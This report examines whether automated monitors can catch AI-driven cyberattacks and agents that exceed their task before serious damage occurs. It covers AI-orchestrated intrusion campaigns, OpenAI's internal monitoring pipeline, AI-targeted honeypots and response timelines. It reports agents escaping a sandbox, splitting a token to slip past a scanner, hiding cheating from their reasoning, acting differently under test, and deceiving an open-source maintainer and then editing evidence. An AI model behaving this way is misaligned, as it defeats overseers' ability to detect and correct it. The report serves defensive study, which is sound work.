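# Can automated monitoring detect hostile AI activity before it does serious damage, and how would we know?

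## Hostile AI activity and how it is monitored

Hostile AI activity is unauthorised or harmful action carried out mostly by an AI system. The system is usually an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. It issues a command, reads the result and picks the next command, sometimes for days. The best-documented cases are intrusions into computer networks. AI companies, security researchers and the organisations that intruders target all run monitors, which are automated systems that read records of activity and raise an alert when the activity looks like an attack. Many monitors now use language models themselves. An alert can prevent damage only if a person or an automatic safeguard acts on it in time.

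### People who attack with AI, and agents that exceed their task

Sometimes a person directs an AI system to cause harm. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, found hackers using them at nearly every stage of a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign against Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets. The people behind such operations often supervise the agents and type few of the commands themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the most notable and novel of the company's recent cases, so it is a better guide to what attackers can do with AI than to what most of them do.

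In other cases, a person gives an agent an ordinary task and the agent takes a step that nobody authorised. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to the chat service Slack. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) and posted the results on the public code-sharing site GitHub. It was working on a public benchmark whose rules ask entrants to submit through GitHub, and it followed those rules instead of OpenAI's. Calling such an action "hostile" therefore doesn't imply malice in the system.

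The difference affects who can detect the activity. A human attacker can choose a model that nobody monitors. An agent that oversteps inside the company that built it runs on that company's machines, where staff can record everything it does.

### The stages of an intrusion and the traces they leave

Intrusions tend to pass through similar stages whether or not a person directs them. Security staff often describe them using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Its entry on a September 2025 espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 gives an example of each stage. The operators manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into attacking about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* confirms a handful of successful break-ins.

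The agents began with reconnaissance, scanning the targets' internet addresses for reachable machines and listing the services running on them. Scanning leaves bursts of connection attempts in firewall and server logs, but these are weak evidence because strangers constantly scan every machine on the internet. Research in public sources leaves no trace at the target.

The agents wrote custom code to gain initial access by exploiting a flaw that lets outsiders make a server send requests for them. The usual traces are an oddly formed request in the web server's log, followed by a connection from that server to an address it has no reason to contact. If an attacker gets in with a stolen password, the only trace may be a login from an unfamiliar place.

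Once inside, an intruder looks for privileges that ordinary accounts lack. Claude Code searched internal user tables for powerful accounts, extracted authentication certificates from configuration files and created a "backdoor" account for later use. New accounts, changed permissions and unusual reads of credential files are rarer than scans, so each one is stronger evidence of an intrusion.

Movement between systems, known as lateral movement, is hard to detect. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the agents used stolen credentials to log in to databases, internal services and logging systems. Each such login looks valid on its own, but unusual patterns of activity can reveal the intrusion, such as an account logging in to machines it has never used or two servers suddenly starting to communicate. An intruder who reaches the logging systems may also be able to alter the records used for monitoring.

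The last stage is theft or damage. The agents queried databases, gathered the results into files and wrote a summary for a human operator to approve before the data left. Typical signs of theft are large database reads, new archives and heavy outbound traffic. Defenders have a last chance to step in while the attacker is gathering files. Deletion and encryption may give them no such chance, because the first clear sign can be the damage itself.

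Attackers use AI more at some stages of an attack than at others. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) classifies 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, and only 6.5% used it for lateral movement. Over the year, the use of AI shifted from gaining access towards what attackers do once inside. The data cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and could study in detail, so the shares may not hold for attackers who escaped notice. The analysis also shows a weakness in measuring danger by counting techniques. The GTG-1002 campaign used 30 techniques, a similar number to many medium-risk actors, and the catalogue had no entry for what set the campaign apart, an agent that chained the stages together and made tactical decisions by itself.

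### Four places to watch from

The company that serves a model can read customers' requests and the model's tool calls. It may see an attack in preparation, before the target has anything to record, and it can connect attempts against many targets. For example, SecurityWeek's *Can AI Early Warning Systems Reboot the Threat Intel Industry?* reports that Google caught state-backed hackers from four countries trying to use its Gemini model for tasks such as reconnaissance of US defence networks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators review suspicious activity, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts and sometimes share what they learned.

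A provider can monitor only its own service. SecurityWeek notes that some hacking groups run open models on private servers, where no provider can observe them. Even on its own service, a provider may be unable to tell an attack from a security test that the target has commissioned. The GTG-1002 operators exploited this by splitting the work into small tasks and inventing personas. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains that privacy commitments can also limit monitoring, since OpenAI's monitors may have less context where the company has promised a customer to retain no data.

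The targeted organisation has the logs of its own machines, knows which actions it authorised, and can close accounts and disconnect servers. It cannot see the attacker's preparation, and usually cannot see the model either. In its logs, a command from an agent looks much the same as one from a person or a script, though speed can be a hint. Few organisations besides Google can combine the target's view with the AI provider's. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the use of Gemini, on the company's own research, and on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response arm, inside organisations that have been attacked.

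A developer that monitors its own internal agents has more complete records than any other observer. It can read the model's written reasoning, measure the model's internal activity, log every tool call and compare all of this with network traffic. But this monitoring doesn't cover other people's agents, and it works only when it is switched on. Diario TI reported that OpenAI's misalignment monitors, which look for behaviour that departs from what the company intends, were not active in the internal cybersecurity tests where the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face began. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most settings, including all internal deployments that use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

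Detailed records can also mislead. OpenAI has seen agents keep cheating in training while leaving the cheating out of their written reasoning. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI therefore does not lower a model's training reward when a monitor flags a sample, because the penalty could teach the model to hide what it is doing.

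Third parties can watch for hostile AI activity with decoy systems, or honeypots, which are fake targets with no legitimate users, so any contact is suspicious. It is hard to tell which visitors are AI agents. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up a decoy server containing instructions that a language model might obey, and measured the time between commands. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and 8 potential AI agents. Such identifications are uncertain. One visitor described in *Hunting for AI hackers* followed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, which looked more like a person working with an AI tool than an agent working alone.

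*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky) describes traps that hold an AI agent in a loop and planted data designed to expose AI attackers. A decoy on the open internet mostly attracts indiscriminate attackers. An intruder with a chosen victim has no reason to visit it, so we can infer little about targeted attacks from a low count there.

### One monitor, step by step

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system that monitors the company's own agents. The system is a useful example because each step is visible, although other monitors differ in detail.

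Monitors read records called telemetry, which here consists of the agent's conversations, reasoning and tool calls, the model's internal activity, and network and system logs. An agent that could edit these records could hide from the monitor, so OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Reading everything closely would cost too much, so the first step is a cheap filter. Small classifiers called activation probes detect worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. It also forwards a random 5% of what the probes do not flag, in case they missed something. The most sensitive work, such as reinforcement learning on frontier models, skips this filter and goes straight to the next step.

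A language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception or unauthorised action. It needs to read sequences of steps, because a single step can look harmless. In one case OpenAI described, a scanner blocked an agent from using an access token. The agent split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them as the program ran, so that the complete token never passed through the scanner.

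If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the events, reads earlier transcripts and can run code in isolation to check the evidence. For sensitive work, a further stage links the transcript with network logs, system telemetry and past incidents. A transcript that mentions a blocked website is weak evidence by itself, but much stronger evidence if a network log shows a completed connection to that site.

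The system then decides whether to alert a person. NDTV Profit reported that high-priority alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, though this does not apply to all work at all hours. According to Diario TI, only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at night, because false alarms are too frequent elsewhere.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that, under rules OpenAI announced in August 2026, human responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Some critical alerts pause the work automatically. OpenAI said the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

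The final step is to act. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central OpenAI service that checks whether each research job still has permission to run. Once a job loses permission, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. This halts the agent, but it doesn't retrieve data that has already left, and it may not stop a program the agent has started on someone else's server.

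### Why a correct alert can come too late

The order of events decides whether any of this machinery prevents harm. Take an invented intrusion at a company whose customer database is the thing to protect:

- 09:00, onset. An agent begins its attack. Usually only a later investigation establishes this moment.
- 09:40, first visible sign. The agent logs in with a stolen password from a machine that has never used that account.
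- 10:10, alert. The monitor flags the login.
- 10:30, critical point. The agent finishes copying the database, and nobody can now prevent the theft.
- 10:50, action. Staff confirm the alert and disable the account.

The alert was correct and came twenty minutes before the critical point, but it did not prevent the theft because the staff needed forty minutes to act on it. Specialists would call the twenty minutes the detection lead time and the forty minutes the response time, so the usable margin between them was negative. The same alert would have prevented the theft if the company's systems had automatically disabled the account at 10:11.

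The critical point also depends on the harm being considered. For the stolen password, it had passed before 09:40. Anyone who wants to judge a monitor fairly has to set the critical point beforehand, since they could otherwise choose one that makes the monitor look better.

Based on OpenAI's figures, well over an hour could pass between an agent's first wrong step and the halt. The company is moving towards reviewing its most sensitive work at least every 30 minutes. The alert could then take 15 minutes to reach someone, and the decision another 30. Control Room adds only 35 seconds. Most cases should go faster. In September 2026 a model reached the internet from an isolated training environment. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

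Delay can also arise between organisations. When a provider bans an attacker's account, the attacker loses access to the model, but any passwords they have already stolen still work. Only the target can cancel those passwords, and it first has to learn that they were stolen.

### Warnings about events and forecasts about models

People also use "early warning" for tests of what a model could do. In August 2026, according to SecurityWeek, OpenAI reported that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. Such a finding can justify delaying a release or tightening security. But it concerns an ability, so there is no onset or critical point to detect, and defenders cannot use it to tell whether an intrusion is under way.

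Tests of how a model tends to behave are closer to monitoring, but they have their own limits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a model may recognise a test and act differently in it. This can even make the model look worse than it is. In one OpenAI study, models prone to reasoning about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Fixed tests can also leave out a behaviour altogether. OpenAI's tests before deployment missed the failures of its long-running model, which the company found by watching the model at work.

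## The case that monitoring can warn in time

The people most confident that monitors can raise the alarm early enough are mostly the threat intelligence teams that run them at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, along with some security researchers elsewhere. These teams have a commercial interest in the answer, since their employers sell the models and, in Google's case, security services too. But they can read records that nobody else can, and they can point to specific mechanisms. An attacker who rents a model from one of these companies has to reveal part of the plan to that company. An autonomous agent works fast and leaves far more traces than a careful person would. Language models can read those traces together, which no team of analysts has time to do. And when something touches a well-placed decoy, the resulting alert is hard to explain as innocent activity.

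### Attackers show the model what they are planning

Late in 2025 a group that Google tracks as UNC6418 used Gemini to search for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw it target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign (deceptive messages meant to steal passwords or plant malware) aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. Google's records therefore contained an early sign of the attack, a list of its targets, before the first message went out and before the targets could have noticed anything. Google disabled the group's accounts, but it does not say whether anyone had flagged the searches before the phishing began.

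In a stronger case from 2026, a Chinese-linked espionage group used Gemini to design an automated attack framework that would observe a target, reason about the next step and carry it out. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), the group got no further than trying to build it, and Google disabled the assets involved. Google acted before there was any intrusion to detect, though the group may have continued with another company's model.

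Some attackers return to an AI model for help partway through a break-in. The Cipher Brief's *AI-Powered Adversaries Require AI-Driven Defenses*, an opinion piece from Google's team, describes Chinese-linked spies who got stuck inside a network and asked Gemini what to do next. One question was how to record passwords on VMware vCenter, which manages an organisation's virtual machines. A provider that sees such a question can infer that someone has probably already broken into a network, and roughly what they want to do there.

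Malware can also depend on an AI provider. A program that Google calls HONESTCUE sends Gemini a fixed request and gets back the source code for its next stage, which it runs in memory without saving a file. This helps it avoid antivirus tools on the victim's machine, but it also leaves a record of the request with Google. Google Threat Intelligence Group concedes that the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that malware sent it.

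A provider can also respond faster than anyone else, because it can refuse to answer. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that block prohibited requests as they arrive, including requests for help with ransomware or bulk data theft. When a block works, the response takes almost no time, so even a late alert can leave enough time to prevent serious damage.

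These warnings depend on attackers using models that somebody monitors. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) said providers' view of attackers would be "brief" because he expected attackers to be running models on their own machines within a year. His prediction has partly come true. In November 2026 the FBI issued a notice about ARTEX, an open-source framework that coordinates several AI agents in an attack and works with whichever model the operator chooses. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the attackers' installations mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash family, which showed no obvious guardrails when the operator described the work as a security test. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't see the traffic to those models.

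Criminals still make an effort to get access to the leading models. In several 2026 cases they broke into companies' cloud accounts to use the victims' AI services, sometimes costing more than $100,000 in a day, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). As long as criminals want the best models enough to steal access to them, the providers will see some of the attacks carried out with those models. But a thief using a stolen account is harder to pick out because the account is in a legitimate customer's name.

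### Which early signs point to a dangerous attacker

Detecting preparation is useful only if the provider can tell which preparation is likely to lead to serious harm. Many people ask a chatbot for malware and never do much with it. The best public data on this are in the longer report by Guru and colleagues, all Anthropic staff, on 832 accounts the company banned.

Automated safeguards and human investigators had found these accounts, and the team kept the ones with enough detail to map onto the ATT&CK catalogue. It summarized each account's activity and extracted the techniques, which gave 13,873 observations. Each account then received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact.

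Anthropic's score adds these parts together, so an account can stand out even if one part is zero. Security teams often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact instead, which makes the whole risk zero if any one of them is zero. Multiplication would give a score of zero to an account whose owner clearly means harm and has built working malware but has no known victim yet. The study describes such an account as the kind of signal Anthropic's systems should "catch early". However, the score measures how worrying an account looks and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

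Most of the early signs were weak indicators of danger. Preparatory work such as writing malware, evasion such as disguising files or code, and writing targeted phishing messages were all roughly as common among the lowest-risk attackers as among the highest-risk ones. The attacker's technical skill and number of techniques correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28 and 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match). Whether the attacker used a chat window or a coding agent made no measurable difference.

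The high-risk accounts stood out for their work inside somebody's network. The 54 that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. Other techniques were three to five times as common among the highest-risk attackers as in the whole group. These included extracting stored passwords, packing up collected data and planting web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder run commands on a web server. Some of this link may come from how the score is calculated, since it counts impact and an attacker who is already inside a network has usually had more impact.

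This pattern makes early warning difficult, because nearly everyone shows the early signs, and the signs that indicate danger come after the break-in. The problem may also be getting worse. Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56%, while observations of people developing tools fell by 12%. Better detection may explain part of the rise.

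The scaffolding that attackers build around a model seems to be an early and telling warning sign. This code lets the model chain the stages of an attack together with little human input, and Anthropic concludes that it is the most durable mark of a dangerous attacker. An attacker has to write and test the code before using it, so if a monitored model helps, the provider can see it being developed. Google's case of the unfinished attack framework fits this pattern. But the evidence in Anthropic's study relies heavily on a single attacker, GTG-1002, and since July 2026 anyone has been able to download ready-made scaffolding called ARTEX. An attacker who downloads it doesn't need to ask Claude or Gemini to design it.

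### Fast agents make a lot of noise

The agents that criminals and spies now use tend to try everything at once, whereas a patient human intruder might try one password, wait a week and try another. In its November 2026 report, quoted by Help Net Security, Google's team says that current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". These frameworks leave recognisable identifiers in network traffic and traces in the code they generate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google has written detection rules for ARTEX based on how it behaves and how much traffic it produces.

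Sally Vincent, a researcher at the security company Exabeam, told Infosecurity Magazine that changes in the volume of activity can reveal an attacker, even one who has valid credentials and uses ordinary tools. An agent that logged in with an accountant's stolen password could stand out by opening forty databases in a morning, which few accountants do.

The operators can also be careless. Google's researchers found one group's attack framework, exploit_agent, and data stolen from its victims on a server the group had left open to the internet. They found another open server with a dashboard that managed more than 23,800 harvested passwords and keys. By early November 2026, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed online, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. An exposed console can let investigators see attacks from the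 attacker's side, which may include attacks that the targets haven't noticed.

An obvious objection is that speed helps the attacker too. The FBI says in its notice that ARTEX's noisy traffic may trigger alerts, but warns that defenders then have little time to coordinate a response. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. People who hold the optimistic view mostly answer that the response has to be automatic. Three hours is plenty for software that can suspend an account within a minute, but very little for a team that has to find the right manager and agree on a plan. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that defenders will have to adopt AI agents of their own or risk falling behind, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

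Agents may not stay this noisy. Google expects them to become stealthier as the tools and models improve, and an operator can tell an agent to work slowly and avoid scanning. The attacker would lose some of the speed that makes agents attractive, and defenders would have more time to notice an attack, but there would be much less of the activity they currently notice.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The GTG-1002 campaign is the best-known case of a provider catching an attack by autonomous agents, and both sides of the debate cite it. Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

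The human operators chose about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The personas they invented for Claude were staff of legitimate security firms carrying out defensive tests. Their framework assigned small jobs, such as scanning a service or checking whether a password worked, to groups of Claude Code instances that worked on several targets in parallel. The framework kept track of the whole attack, so no single instance needed information about the larger operation.

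Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, the agents spent one to four hours on the way from a first scan to a foothold in the target's network, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Working through a victim's database took the agents another two to six hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion, according to Anthropic's shorter account. At its peak the system made thousands of requests, often several per second. (The company first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.)

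The cover story hid the operators long enough for them to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity triggered detection in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its findings on 13 November, though outside researchers dispute how much of its account the published evidence supports.

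Detection came too late to prevent a handful of intrusions, which Anthropic confirmed had succeeded. In at least one of them, the agents had mapped the victim's internal network and identified its most valuable systems. There is also evidence that the operators passed their access on to other teams for longer-term use, which a ban on their Claude accounts could not undo. The warning may still have helped the victims limit the damage.

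The bans may have protected some of the other targets, roughly 25 in all, but the agents may also have failed by themselves. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. These mistakes could also help defenders, since every attempt to use a bad password adds a failed login to the target's records.

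The optimistic reading is that this was a first encounter and that the activity was detectable. The agents kept up a pace that no human team could match, and some of their work ran across sessions lasting several days, so a monitor built to look for that pattern might have caught them much sooner. Anthropic evidently thought so. It improved its cyber-focused classifiers and said it was prototyping "proactive early detection systems for autonomous cyber attacks". This argument depends on monitors of that kind, and Anthropic, which had the best view of the campaign, was still building them in November 2025.

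### Linking signals that look harmless one at a time

Each small job in the GTG-1002 campaign resembled requests that security professionals send Claude every day. The evidence lay in the combination.

Combining several signs can make the evidence of an attack much stronger. Suppose that each of three signs turns up ten times as often in attacks as in honest security work. If the signs are independent, all three turn up together a thousand times as often in attacks. Real signs overlap, because an honest tester who scans a network is also likely to try passwords on it, so the true gain is smaller. But the three signs together can still justify a response when none of them would alone.

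Language models can do this kind of linking across thousands of requests an hour, which is too many for the human analysts who have always done it. Anthropic's investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyze the GTG-1002 data after the first alert. This shows that a model can speed up an investigation, but not that it can start one. The company is now developing signals that apply to whole sequences. Guru and colleagues list several signals of this kind, including long chains of steps without human input and moments when the AI changes direction on its own.

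The same study found that the highest-risk attackers were often not the noisiest, and GTG-1002 itself did not stand out by its number of techniques, which suggests that such signals are necessary. This finding is in tension with the argument that noise will expose agents. Noise may be enough to catch a criminal running ARTEX with the default settings, while more capable attackers have to be caught by the pattern of their actions. The idea is sound, but Anthropic does not give catch rates for its new signals, so there is still little public evidence of how well they work.

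It also works only when one observer can see enough of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the company increasingly finds attackers using several AI models. Help Net Security described a Chinese-linked espionage group that used a tool to switch between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex while writing exploits and phishing messages. The three companies may each have seen a few harmless-looking fragments of that operation. To link such fragments as they arrived, the companies would have to cooperate much more closely than they do through periodic reports.

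### Decoys built for AI agents

With decoys, defenders don't have to search through a mass of legitimate activity. A decoy can be a whole server or just a fake password hidden in a configuration file. Nobody needs that password for their job, so an attempt to log in with it nearly always means that someone has been reading files they shouldn't. A few innocent explanations remain, such as a security test that another department ordered.

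Researchers began to adapt decoys to AI agents in late 2024. Reworr and Volkov built a decoy server with planted instructions for language models. A system called Mantis, published at about the same time, used similar instructions to make agents sabotage their own attacks. Both relied on prompt injection, the planting of text that a model will mistake for a command. Developers have since trained their models to resist this technique.

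In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) show that the older method has become much less effective. They planted a standard prompt injection asking the attacking agent to name its model, and ran 30 attacks with five models. No agent named its model correctly. Every agent recognised the injection during the attack, and many then warned their operator that the machine was probably a trap.

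The replacement method makes the agent identify itself to get what it is looking for, instead of giving it instructions. One trap is a fake server that appears to hold the keys and database passwords for a group of substations. To open a session, the agent has to fill in a technical field naming the model it runs on. Agents often enter an old name first, such as GPT-4o, so the server rejects the names of retired models and obvious placeholders, and the agent tries again. In the same comparison, this method obtained the model's true name in 14 of 15 attacks.

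The trap then requires a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change before it releases the keys, as a well-run company would. Models have distinctive writing habits, which the researchers call an accent. The researchers' software breaks these written answers into sequences of two to five characters and compares the pattern with samples from known models.

Another trap identifies the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. It holds a request open for 150 seconds and records when the caller gives up, because different harnesses have different time limits. It also leaks three fake credentials in different formats. Some harnesses mask certain formats before the model sees them, so the form in which a credential comes back helps identify the harness.

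The team tested the traps on 15 models, mostly in three popular harnesses, with seven kinds of attack. They identified the right model in 90 to 92% of runs, using the declared name when there was a valid one and the writing style otherwise. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. Most of the accuracy came from the names, since style alone was right only about half the time. In a separate experiment, they picked the right harness out of four in 92% of runs.

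They also told six of the models to lie about their identity, and the models usually did. Accuracy based on declared names fell from 95% to 8%. Writing style still identified the model in 77% of these runs when the researchers had writing samples for every model involved. The researchers suggest trusting a declared name only if they have writing samples for that model, which brought overall accuracy back to 79%. However, all the false names in this test belonged to models outside their collection. An attacker who used the name of a model in the collection would get past this rule.

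These figures measure how well the traps distinguish one AI agent from another. Every visitor in the experiments was an agent, so the results don't show how often the method would mistake a person or a simple script for an agent. The visit itself provides the early warning, and the fingerprint helps identify who could help. A hospital that knew which model was attacking it could contact the company serving that model, which might then cut off the attacker. A small deployment on the internet has already recorded real attacks, including one by a DeepSeek model in a harness the team had not studied.

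A separate experiment, *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), connects the alert to an automatic response. Before any attack, an AI model reads a web application's source code and plans where to put fake pages and fake credentials. All the fake pages sit at addresses that do not exist in the real application, so ordinary users have no reason to visit them. Software then watches each visitor and flags as a suspect anyone who shows an attack pattern or sends a burst of requests for missing pages. If the suspect touches a decoy or attacks a spot that the plan marked as weak, the software treats the suspicion as confirmed and sends every new request from that visitor to an isolated copy of the application that contains fake secrets.

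The researchers tested two attackers on 40 applications with known vulnerabilities. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of the real applications without decoys and 5 with them. The other attacker, ARTEX, broke into 20 without decoys and none with them, though only 31 of its 40 runs with decoys were valid. On 20 further applications not used in the design, ARTEX's break-ins fell from 15 to none. In about half of its runs against the decoys, ARTEX's attack worked on the copy. These working exploits reached nothing of value because the alert came before the critical point and the response was immediate.

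An attacker can still do damage with whatever it sends to the real application before touching a decoy. An agent that found the real flaw on its first attempt would get through, and agents can recognise and avoid some decoys if their operators tell them what to look for. The experiment also made attackers easy to track, because each one's traffic arrived through its own channel. On the open internet, an intruder who changed address would look like a new visitor with no record of earlier activity.

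Decoys are also recording these attackers in real operations. Amazon's network of decoy sensors, MadPot, recorded ARTEX agents at work between 3 October and 5 November 2026, The Vanguard USA reports. The largest campaign stole keys to AI services and used them to pay for the computing that found more keys. Attackers had already been using ARTEX against real organisations since at least August. The sensors showed Amazon in detail how the campaign worked, which could help organisations that the attackers had not yet reached.

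## The case that warnings come too late

Few people in the field think monitoring is useless, but pessimists argue that it often catches attackers only after they have taken what they came for. Much of the evidence comes from the companies that run the monitors. Google's threat analysts supply some of the best cases for early warning, but they also reported in September 2026 that attackers are using AI more autonomously, which leaves defenders less time to respond, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026).

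### An intrusion timed to the second

The most precise public timeline of an AI-led intrusion comes from Sysdig, a cloud security company. On 10 May 2026, an attacker broke into an internet-facing server running marimo, a browser-based notebook for writing and running code. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) uses the recorded commands to reconstruct what happened next.

The attacker began searching the server for saved passwords and keys within 30 seconds of connecting, and found two credentials for the victim's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. That account held the key to a bastion, a gateway machine that staff use to reach internal servers. From the bastion, an AI agent ran eight short sessions in parallel and copied an internal database in under two minutes.

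Clark puts the whole attack at under an hour, but his own timestamps run from 18:23:44 to 19:32:23, which is nearly 69 minutes. For most of that time the attacker did nothing the victim could have seen: 48 minutes passed between the end of the session on the notebook server and the first use of a stolen credential. The time available to a defender therefore depends heavily on which step raised the alarm. If we take the critical point to be the first copying of stored credentials from the database, at 19:32:01, the detection lead times would have been:

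| Step that triggers the alert | Time left |
|---|---|
| Search for credentials on the notebook server | 68 minutes |
| First use of a stolen credential at AWS | 5 minutes 30 seconds |
| First login to the bastion | 1 minute 31 seconds |

A team alerted to the search immediately could have cancelled the stolen credentials with time to spare, but one alerted only to the bastion login would have been too late. The earliest sign is also the most ambiguous, because ordinary programs read configuration files too, though they rarely read several kinds within seconds.

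The attacker also made the later steps harder to spot. Twelve requests for the bastion key reached AWS within 22 seconds from 11 addresses on Cloudflare's network. A rule that counts requests per address would have recorded only one or two from each.

Clark infers from the commands that an AI agent was at work. The agent guessed which tables the database contained, and one of its guesses did not match the software that the others fitted. It also left a planning note in Chinese, meaning "see what else we can do", among commands that arrived every few seconds from six addresses. This is persuasive evidence that an agent was at work on the bastion, but that stage covers only the last two minutes of the attack. The attacker may have carried out the earlier steps with conventional tools. So the case shows how fast an agent can finish an attack, but it is much weaker evidence on whether AI shortened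 the attack as a whole.

Clark describes the change as more a reduction in effort than a new capability. Scripts could always run fast, but someone had to write them for a particular kind of target. An agent can work out its next step in an unfamiliar network, so attackers can now move quickly through systems that nobody has written a script for.

### What other attack times measure

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse adds several cases linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. At one software company, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft in hours. In another case, they started with one developer's stolen access token and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later.

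A third group of victims had even less opportunity to respond. After breaking into a software provider, the attackers took about 34 hours to copy more than 2,100 sets of access tokens belonging to over 40 of its corporate customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The tokens were in the provider's records, so the customers' own monitors probably had nothing to detect until someone used the tokens.

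Google described a criminal who used several AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours, CyberInsider reports. An AI company whose investigators take a day to review an account would have missed both the preparation and the launch. The six-hour figure doesn't show how long any victim had between first access and serious damage.

These figures are not averages, because Anthropic and Google pick notable cases, and fast attacks are more notable than slow ones. Speed is also a poor guide to harm. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

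How long an attack takes also depends on the target. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to gain control of the network's research systems. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

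This is somewhat encouraging, because fifteen hours of probing gives a security team far more to notice, and far longer to act, than the five minutes available at AWS in the Sysdig case. An organisation that hardens its network also gives its monitors more time. However, although AISI ran automatic protection on the machines, no people or AI systems responded to alerts. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove a model could evade a capable security team. Real attacks could also take longer, because a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and AISI tested them with their safeguards switched off.

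But the delay from hardening is shrinking. The earlier GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours on the same network, and its successor cut that by almost two thirds.

### How long people take to respond

The OpenAI targets described earlier give a rough idea of how long a fast human response takes. They add up to about 46 minutes from alert to halt, and the halt itself takes only the last 35 seconds. In the Sysdig case, this would have been fast enough only if the first search for credentials had triggered the alert.

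Most defenders are in a worse position than this comparison suggests. OpenAI's figures are for its own agents on its own machines, where it has already decided who is allowed to stop what. A company under attack from outside may have to find out who owns the affected server, which passwords were on it, and whether anyone can switch it off outside working hours.

Noticing the activity can take much longer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed several incidents in which models undergoing cybersecurity tests targeted real people and organisations. Detection took at least several days, and in some cases weeks or months, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. The organisations overseeing these models were the ones best placed to record what they did.

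In one of AISI's tests, an agent invented identities and used them to try to persuade a maintainer to approve malicious code for an open-source project. When somebody warned that the code was malware, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. An investigator who relied on those posts a few days later could have reached the wrong conclusion.

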